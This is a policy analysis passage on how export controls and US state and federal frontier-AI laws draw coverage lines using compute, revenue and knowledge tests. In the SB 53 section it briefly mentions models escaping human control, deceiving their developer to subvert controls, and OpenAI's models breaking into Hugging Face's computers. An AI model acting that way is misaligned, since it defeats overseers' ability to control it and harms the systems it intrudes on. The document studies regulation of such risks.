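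The catch-alls are in part 744 of the EAR. The March 2024 edition, BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), contains controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons uses, on military-intelligence users in certain countries, and on work involving supercomputers and advanced chips. Part 744 also contains the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

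An everyday product can need an export licence if the buyer is on the Entity List. BIS (2026) announced in June that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million for sending about $72 million worth of sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates. The sensors had a broad range of consumer uses, and Bosch had shipped them from outside the United States. It still needed a licence because the sensors relied on American technology and because of who the buyer was.

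Most of the other catch-alls depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which the EAR define broadly. It includes both positive knowledge that something is true or substantially certain to happen and "an awareness of a high probability" that it is or will. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids them, so a seller can be found to have knowledge if he stops asking questions because he suspects the answer. The blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement notes that the standard has been in the EAR since 1996, and that American anti-bribery law has applied the same standard to bribes paid through agents since 1988.

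BIS can also require a licence by telling an exporter that it needs one, which lawyers call an "is informed" notice. The notice can cover a single shipment, or specified items for a particular buyer, if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the items will be put to a prohibited use. A senior official must approve the notice, which can be given by phone if a signed letter follows within two working days. It also stops goods already in transit. BIS used such notices in April 2025 to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. An exporter that has received no notice must still apply for a licence if it has knowledge of a prohibited use.

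### One drill, three buyers

Suppose an American company makes an ordinary electric drill. No entry on the control list describes it, so it is EAR99. Three buyers order fifty drills each. The first is a furniture factory in Germany. The second is a furniture factory in a country that BIS has placed in Country Group D:4, its group for missile concerns. The third is in the same country as the second, and its purchasing manager says the drills are for a plant that assembles rockets with a range of 500 kilometres.

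The company can sell drills to the furniture factories without a licence. The sale to the rocket plant needs one, because the missile catch-all applies when an exporter knows that an item will help to produce rockets with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a D:4 country. No licence exception is available. BIS would consider whether fifty drills would make a "material contribution" to the rocket programme, and would refuse the licence if it thought so. If the manager had mentioned rockets but not their range, and the company couldn't find out the range, the sale would still need a licence.

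If the manager had said nothing and nothing else about the order had looked odd, the company could lawfully have shipped the drills to the same plant, unless BIS had sent it a notice. A catch-all therefore misses dangerous sales whenever neither the exporter nor BIS knows how the goods will be used.

Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation also relies on official notices and the exporter's knowledge, but it leaves more of the decision to the authorities. A European exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if its national authority has told it that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or illegally exported military equipment. An exporter that becomes aware of such a use on its own must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation, whereas in the United States the exporter's knowledge triggers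 the requirement directly. The EU's "aware" test is also narrower than the American one, though EU governments may extend Article 4 to exporters that have grounds for suspicion.

### How few exports need a licence

According to Part 730, "a relatively small percentage" of covered exports require an application. GAO's figures for 2005 come from customs data obtained by special request. They exclude exports to Canada and the few exports that companies still declared on paper.

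| Exports subject to the EAR, 2005 | Value | Share exported without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| On the control list | About $70 billion | 98.5% |
| EAR99 | About $555 billion | 99.98% |
| Total | About $625 billion | 99.8% |

Licensed exports came to about $1.2 billion and unlicensed ones to about $624 billion. Even goods on the control list seldom needed a licence, because most either went to countries for which no licence was required or fell under an exception.

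In fiscal 2021 companies exported $7.4 billion of goods under licence, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg give as 0.4% of all American exports. They exported another $15.2 billion, or 0.9%, under licence exceptions. Part of the rise since 2005 reflects the transfer of many military items from the State Department to BIS, which began in 2013. Those items accounted for 31% of the applications BIS handled in fiscal 2021. GAO's 2005 share also has a different denominator, since it counts only exports subject to the EAR rather than all American exports.

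BIS approved 86% of applications that year, denied 1.7%, and returned the rest without a decision. For most applicants, the licence requirement means a delay and some official scrutiny rather than a ban.

More recent American figures are for licence applications and can't be converted into a share of exports. BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, in an average of 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives about 30,500 applications for calendar 2025 and an average of 62 days.

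The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives a newer figure for the EU, putting authorised dual-use trade in 2024 at €77.6 billion, or 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world. That total includes trade under general authorisations, which work much like American licence exceptions, so the closer American comparison is 1.3%.

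### A compute threshold that never took effect

The covered class already included AI models, so BIS could control them without widening it. In January 2025 it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which extended licence requirements for advanced chips and added an entry for model weights to the control list. The law firm Akin Gump identifies the entry as ECCN 4E091 in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

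The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how BIS narrowed the control. A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export such weights anywhere except to countries under an American arms embargo. The control did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if those closed models were trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

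The last exclusion would have released a closed model from the control once somebody released a stronger open-weight model, without any action by BIS. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the developer of an ageing model above 10^25 FLOP has to argue that the model should no longer be covered.

Because open weights are excluded, a developer might need a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS excluded them because controlling a file that anyone can download achieves little. But public technology is outside the EAR, so BIS also can't use an "is informed" notice or most of the catch-alls to control published weights. Controlling them would require widening the class of items the EAR covers. A separate rule still bans American citizens and companies from supporting weapons programmes, whatever materials they use.

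On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded a year later that the rule had remained legally in effect. GAO also decided that the order not to enforce it was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the unenforced rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

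The formal repeal took until late 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, links it to an exemption for American companies in five countries. The exemption is in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, so the repeal was probably part of the same rule. BIS can change its triggers much faster than the European Commission can amend the AI Act. The Diffusion Rule also shows that an administration can switch a trigger off by press release and leave companies unsure for eighteen months whether it still binds them.

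### Catch-alls for chips and cloud services

On the day it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It applied the existing catch-alls and created no new control. BIS said that access to advanced chips for training could help China, and other countries under an American arms embargo, with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It gave three examples of activities that might therefore need a licence:

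- exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in one of those countries;
- handing over chips that are already abroad to someone who will use them that way;
- providing support or services for such training, if the provider is an American person or company.

The statement sets no compute threshold, so a small training run could count. It also leaves unclear what the exporter must know. The general condition is knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, but the examples refer only to knowledge that the training is for a company from one of the listed countries. On a strict reading, a cloud provider with a Chinese customer that trains AI shopping assistants needs no licence. A cautious provider might still refuse the customer, especially since BIS warned that it could put foreign companies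 on the Entity List for supporting such training even if they had broken no rule.

In November 2026 BIS adopted a trigger that is easier to check, because the exporter no longer has to work out what the customer's model is for. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new end-use control on advanced computing items for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned buyers.

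### China's list of AI technologies

China took a different approach in a draft it published on 16 October 2026. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The prohibited entries include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical information infrastructure.

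China's draft catalogue is closer to the narrow design, because each entry describes a particular technology. Global Times describes entries that cover models based on the data behind them and agents based on the users they serve, with no mention of training compute. The draft also covers technology for designing certain AI chips. China's Export Control Law of 2020 has a catch-all for unlisted goods and technology, but the catalogue does not.

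The draft also treats remote access differently. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, which let a foreign customer use a model that stays on the developer's computers. A month later the United States moved to control remote access. The difference makes sense given what each government wants to protect. Renting a chip gives a customer nearly all of its usefulness, but sending questions to a model doesn't give them the technology behind it.

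EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register some transfers in advance. The Chinese government evidently did not want to leave transfers unregulated while it finished the list.

### Screening every customer or waiting for the list

The usual complaint about knowledge tests is that they make every exporter screen every customer, since almost any sale could turn out to need a licence. BIS has made related arguments. In Part 730, it defends the length of the control list by arguing that broader, more subjective criteria would leave exporters dependent on officials' interpretations. In a summary of its licensing for China, BIS (2024) called clear lines based on technical capability "more durable and effective" than relying only on particular companies and case-by-case reviews.

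Exporters must check a large amount of trade to find a few problem sales. According to GAO, American companies sent China about $33 billion of EAR99 goods without a licence in 2005 and less than $3 million with one, so only about one dollar in 11,600 was licensed. Worldwide, most licensed EAR99 exports went to Cuba, where an embargo required the licence regardless of what the exporter knew. GAO's figures understate the effect of the catch-alls because they leave out sales that exporters dropped or BIS blocked.

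For most sellers, the burden is lighter than the complaint implies. BIS's standing guidance says that unless there are warning signs, an exporter doesn't have to verify what its customer tells it. The drill maker can rely on that. A cloud company has more difficulty, because it usually can't see what a customer's model is for, and under the 2025 policy statement a Chinese headquarters was reason enough to start asking questions. The complaint is therefore strongest for the AI products that BIS now cares about most.

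Weak enforcement makes the burden less fair, because only careful companies then pay for screening. A Senate report of December 2024 criticised BIS for never having imposed significant penalties on companies that knew only of a high probability of a violation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard* (2025). Michael Huneke, a trade lawyer quoted in the article, thought BIS was preparing to use the high-probability part of the definition. The two largest export penalties that BIS highlights in its latest annual report, $252 million for Applied Materials and $95 million for Cadence, both involved buyers on the Entity List.

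Defenders of catch-alls reply that lists always lag behind technology, and the record supports them. In 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU's list after delays in decision-making had kept governments from agreeing on them internationally. BIS has a series of temporary list entries for items whose final classification it is still considering. In May 2025 BIS could apply catch-alls to AI training immediately, whereas listing model weights had required a full regulation, which it never enforced. But those catch-alls covered only training for weapons or military intelligence, and BIS needed a new regulation to go further.

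Lists lag, but a knowledge test isn't necessarily the best remedy. BIS can add a company to the Entity List or send an "is informed" notice about as quickly, and the exporter then knows which sales need a licence. But BIS has to find out about the problem first, and a salesperson will often hear of it sooner. A knowledge test makes use of what the salesperson hears, provided the seller is honest. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia.

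## American frontier AI laws: tests of compute and revenue

The 10^26 FLOP threshold that BIS chose for model weights had appeared more than a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Congress have since used the same figure. Their laws and bills differ mainly in which other tests they combine with it, such as a company's revenue, and in who may change the figure.

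### Two definitions in one executive order

The order required companies to report to the federal government on their "dual-use foundation models". Its main definition described these models largely by what they could do. They had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses, and to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model from the definition.

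A developer would struggle to apply that description before training a model, and perhaps afterwards too. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied a test to use until then. A model met this temporary test if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences. A protein model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations would have counted, while a chatbot trained with a hundred times as many would not have.

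The order left the "set of technical conditions" to the Commerce Department, so the department could have chosen a different measure. *Legal Considerations* contrasts this with SB 1047, which would have let its regulator change only the numbers. Commerce had not finished its definition when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models that met either a compute test or a performance test. A model met the performance test if it did as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 would. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost floor, calculated at average cloud prices when training began, and required a model to meet both the cost and compute tests.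 The final version also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

A little algebra shows how differently the two versions would have aged. Let E be the compute that a developer currently needs to match a 10^26 model from 2024, and let p be the current price of one operation. The smallest training run that each version covers is then roughly:

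May 2024 version: min(10^26, E)

Final version: max(10^26, $100 million ÷ p)

Technical progress can move the thresholds in the May and final versions in opposite directions without any decision by a regulator. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $150 million at first and that E starts at 10^26, so both versions have the same threshold. If training methods then become four times as efficient and the price of compute falls by two-thirds, the threshold in the May version drops to 2.5 × 10^25, because that much compute now buys the performance of the older model. The threshold in the final version rises to 2 × 10^26, because a 10^26 run now costs only $50 million.

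The May version would have been harder to apply, since a developer had to predict benchmark results before training. Its performance standard was also fixed at the level of 2024, so in time it would have covered many ordinary models. The final version had a worse fault, because it would have excluded powerful models just as more people could afford to train them. Training cost is a reasonable measure of whether a developer can afford compliance, but a fall in chip prices lowers that cost without making the model safer.

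The cost floor would also have limited the regulator's power, starting in 2027, to reset the compute figure. In the example, cutting the figure to 2.5 × 10^25 would have added no models trained at that level, because training one would cost about $12.5 million, which is below the floor. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, their comments on that draft, that the final bill had no way to update its scope except for inflation. This is wrong, because the text let the regulator reset the compute figure, but the regulator could not have used that power to reach models below the cost floor.

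### How SB 53 narrows its covered class

The governor's veto changed what legislators asked of developers. The state bills that followed put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the test of model cost with a test of company revenue.

The law defines an AI model about as widely as the AI Act defines an AI system. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) then narrows that class in four steps:

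- A foundation model is an AI model that has broad training data, is designed for generality of output and can adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
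- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A developer must meet each of SB 53's conditions in turn, so they work like the conditions joined by "and" in SB 1047. A specialised weather model is outside the law however much compute it takes to train, because it isn't general. SB 53 also has no lower threshold for biological models, so it imposes no duties on a developer for the protein model that the executive order would have covered.

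The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the compute that the company itself has used. The EU's guidelines cover this case with the one-third rule, while SB 53 has no explicit rule for it.

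| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
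| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Give staff an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |

The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Most companies would put these on a product page anyway. A large developer's framework must cover much more, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages a model that might get around oversight. The developer chooses the framework's content but must then comply with it, review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

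Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The reporting duty covers fewer incidents than its name suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to injury or death. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, its developer would probably have to report the incident only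 if the model had also deceived the developer. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Three developers under SB 53

Three hypothetical developers can illustrate these tests. A retailer with $40 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations. A small laboratory with $20 million in revenue trains one with 1.5 × 10^26. A large AI company with $2 billion in revenue trains one with 3 × 10^26.

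The retailer has no duties under SB 53, even if its model is the most capable of the three. The laboratory is a frontier developer and has the four duties in the upper half of the table. The AI company is a large frontier developer and has all eight.

If the retailer later trained its model with another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The retailer already meets the revenue test, so it would go from no duties to all eight. If it had planned the extra training from the start, it would have been a frontier developer from the day training began.

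The laboratory could stay in the lighter tier for a long time, because investment doesn't count as revenue. Even if it raised $5 billion and trained a leading model, it would not need a framework while it sold almost nothing. If a company with high revenue bought it, it would move up immediately, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. Otherwise it would move up in the January after its revenue passed $500 million. Supporters of entity-based triggers often prefer to measure research spending, which would cover such a laboratory sooner.

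Outsiders would have trouble telling which of these companies the law covers. Legislators like compute thresholds partly because others can verify compute, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose how much it used or to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, may have to depend on a whistleblower or outside estimates. There could also be disputes over which compute counts. The definition mentions training and later modifications but not failed runs or the generation of artificial training data, and the statute has no equivalent to the EU's detailed counting rules.

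### Who may change California's definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. According to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the first assessment is due by 1 January 2027, with another due every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. It should also align the definitions with any federal ones, as far as that suits the law's purpose.

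The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. SB 53's wide definition of an AI model therefore does little to help the law keep up with the technology. California would have to amend the law to cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, just as it would if the law defined AI narrowly. The legislature found that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

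Arnold and Bernardo had urged California to build in faster updates. They acknowledged that legislators fear an agency might stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. To prevent this, they proposed a purpose clause, which could, for example, limit any extension to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. An agency could then change the threshold within those limits without a new legislative vote. They also proposed using compute as a first filter and adding capability tests, which would have revived part of the approach in the May version of SB 1047.

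### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered some models made by distillation, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The act prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

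Amendments in March 2026 removed the deployment ban and replaced the spending test with a revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups the amended Act with SB 53 because both use the threshold of 10^26 operations and apply a revenue test only to large developers. The change matters most for companies like the invented laboratory, which would have had the same duties as the large AI company under the original Act if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for its model, but has the lighter set under the amended Act.

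Distillation creates a gap in California's law, as it does in the EU's. A large developer that released only a small model distilled from its frontier model would still need a framework for the frontier model, but would not have to publish a transparency report for the model the public uses. The original RAISE Act addressed this gap with a separate test for distilled models.

Illinois' SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three laws, but it appears to have since become law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill listed it among the state "statutes" by late July 2026, and ARI's August count included three states. The Illinois definitions largely follow California's, but large developers must also hire independent auditors.

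New York and Illinois are stricter than California in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Large frontier developers must also keep the state informed of their ownership and business details. Regulators learn from these filings who is already in the top tier, but nothing about companies just below 10^26.

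### Federal bills in December 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills before Congress: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft defined AI in four alternative ways, one of which was any system designed to think or act like a human. It limited its frontier duties to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. To count as large, a developer needed more than $500 million. The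 $50 million threshold would have exempted the invented laboratory from every frontier duty, including incident reporting. Starting in 2028, the director of a federal AI centre would have recommended changes to the definitions each year, much as California's Department of Technology does. The draft would also have blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulates AI model development.

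In July the same sponsors turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removed the revenue condition for the lowest tier and added a third tier, with revenue and spending both counted over the previous three years:

| Tier in the July FRONTIER Act | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish reports on models and report incidents |
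| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Follow a published framework and pass a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

All three tiers require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the retailer would again have no duties. The laboratory would be in the lowest tier unless its spending and sales both grew. If the AI company had earned $3 billion and spent $6 billion on AI over three years, it would be in the middle tier. The spending test identifies well-funded developers earlier than California's revenue test does, but a developer that spends billions and sells nothing would still be excluded from the higher tiers, because they require both spending and sales.

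The July bill would have let a Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This conflicts with the bill's instruction that the official set each threshold to include the developers who present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms. When better algorithms make a smaller training run dangerous, following that instruction would mean lowering the compute threshold, which only Congress could have done.

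A power only to raise the threshold addresses the fear of overreach that Arnold and Bernardo described, though a purpose clause could have done that without ruling out a lower threshold. Another bill, from 2025, would have allowed changes in either direction but made them harder. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

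The July bill would also have given the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only after a new finding of danger. The power would have covered developers in all three tiers but not the retailer's model, however dangerous it was. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills.

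Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Mistakes in deciding which models count would therefore have worse consequences than under SB 53, because a harmless model above the threshold would have to wait for approval and a dangerous one below it could be released without any. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills by their duties and powers, and give no compute or revenue figures for MONITOR or SAFE.

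The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. A federal agency could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much compute and other inputs they use. The government could therefore adjust what covered companies must do without changing which companies are covered. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes", but the announcement sets no coverage threshold and names nobody who could change one. Under the discussion draft, emergency powers would begin almost immediately and most other measures would start 18 months later, so any compute threshold in the final text would be a year and a half old by the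 time those measures began.

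## Legal and economic theory on drawing a line inside a wide class

Laws on frontier AI combine loose definitions with exact numbers, and legal scholars have studied the choice between the two since the 1970s. They call an exact command, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, a rule. A looser command, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is a standard, and a court decides afterward what the standard required.

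### What rules and standards cost

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that a precise law is easier to obey and enforce, but takes more work to write and will be over-inclusive in some cases and under-inclusive in others. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires once, in advance, whereas people have to guess what a standard requires and a court settles it afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to create, and standards more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because they can easily find out what it requires.

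The choice then depends on how often people will apply the law. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $10,000 per application, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $100,000 per application. The rule is cheaper after 20 applications. Every developer that has to ask whether the law covers it is applying the law, and these developers far outnumber the few companies that train frontier models. Counting only those few companies seems to favour a standard, but a rule with a numerical threshold lets nearly all developers answer in minutes. The rule loses some of this advantage if technical change forces the regulator to rewrite it every year.

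A wide definition with a numerical trigger combines a standard with a rule. In the AI Act, "significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities" are standards. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a rule that spares most developers from interpreting "high-impact capabilities", though the Commission can return to that standard to designate a model below the threshold. The export catch-alls do the reverse. Exporters can easily tell that an item is subject to the EAR, because nearly everything is, but the trigger is their "knowledge", a standard that is expensive for a cloud provider to apply.

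Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law is. Many of a compute threshold's errors come from its simplicity, and lawmakers can add conditions, such as California's revenue test, and still have a rule. Simple commands can also encourage schemes to get round them, as Kaplow (1997) discusses in *General Characteristics of Rules*.

### Schuett's objection, tested

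Schuett sets six requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive, and it should not be under-inclusive. It must be precise enough to determine whether a given case falls under it. It should also be understandable to non-experts, easy to apply, and able to remain usable as technology advances. He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements. He would have laws drop the term "AI" and name the sources of risk: technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), applications such as facial recognition, and capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment.

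His complaint about over-inclusion is much weaker when the definition carries few duties. Proportionality concerns burdens, so the maker of a chess program has little reason to object to it counting as AI if that brings almost no duties. The AI Act follows his advice in its narrower categories, since Annex III lists applications and the systemic-risk tier refers to capabilities.

The complaint about precision is stronger. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 systems in the worked example are doubtful cases of AI, and that 10 of those would meet the trigger if they counted as AI. The doubt doesn't matter to the owners of the other 90. The owners of the 10 face either the full duties or none, depending on a vague word, like the lender that scores applicants with logistic regression. A wide definition avoids this problem only if the trigger selects nothing near the definition's edge. SB 53 meets that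 condition, because nobody will seriously argue that a general-purpose model trained with 10^26 operations isn't AI. The AI Act's use triggers can select doubtful cases, because lenders and employers also use ordinary statistics.

### Who gains by stopping short

Suppose that training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP brings duties costing $5 million, however large the model is. A developer gains by staying just under that threshold if a larger model would earn less than $5 million in extra profit before paying for them.

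To find out which developers those are, assume that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a developer's revenue, while the cost of training rises in proportion to compute. Profit is then

V ln C − pC

where C is the compute, p is its price per operation, and V is larger for developers that can earn more from a strong model. Without the law, a developer would choose C = V/p. If that is x times the threshold, stopping at the threshold costs the developer

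$100 million × (x ln x − x + 1)

| Planned training run | Profit lost by stopping at 10^26 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $0.5 million | Stop short |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | $4.1 million | Stop short |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $10.8 million | Cross and comply |
| 3 × 10^26 | $130 million | Cross and comply |

The break-even point is about 1.33 × 10^26 operations. Developers who would otherwise train just above the threshold lose little by stopping at it, because the last bit of compute in a well-chosen training run is worth barely more than it costs. A leading laboratory that wants to use three times the threshold would not shrink its training run to save $5 million. The economic model therefore predicts a cluster of training runs just below the threshold and a gap just above it, with the largest developers unaffected.

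If the price of compute falls by two-thirds, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $33 million and the break-even point rises to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Duties with a fixed cost therefore give developers more reason to avoid a fixed line as training gets cheaper.

In this example, a developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold ends up with a slightly weaker model, as Heim and Koessler expect. But suppose it could instead move 30% of its compute into work that doesn't count, at a cost of $1 million. Developers planning runs between about 1.14 and 1.43 × 10^26 operations would do this, and their models would be as strong as before. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier AI in 2023, warned that strict duties tied to compute would encourage this kind of creative accounting. They compared it to American financial reporting, where institutions must report transactions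 above $10,000 and many people split larger ones to stay below that amount. Splitting a transaction for that purpose is a crime, which makes it evasion rather than avoidance.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

The jump also raises a question of fairness. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a law smooth if a gradual change in its input produces a gradual change in its output, and bumpy if a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he likens a smooth law to a dimmer switch and argues that leading theories of punishment call for smooth laws, but criminal law often isn't smooth. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, likewise describes how a tiny change in harm or culpability can drastically change the outcome.

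Compute thresholds are bumpy in both ways because extra compute adds no duties between the AI Act's two thresholds, while a small increase across the upper one adds several at once. The 30% tolerance for error in compute estimates makes this harder to defend. Two models reported at 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP may have used the same amount of compute, in which case only estimation error would put them on different sides of the upper threshold.

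Replacing the number with a standard wouldn't help. As Kolber points out, the distinction between smooth and bumpy laws is different from the one between rules and standards. A fine that rises with each mile per hour over the limit is a smooth rule. The standard of reasonable care is bumpy, because a driver who was slightly too careless can owe damages for the whole accident, while one who was barely careful enough owes nothing.

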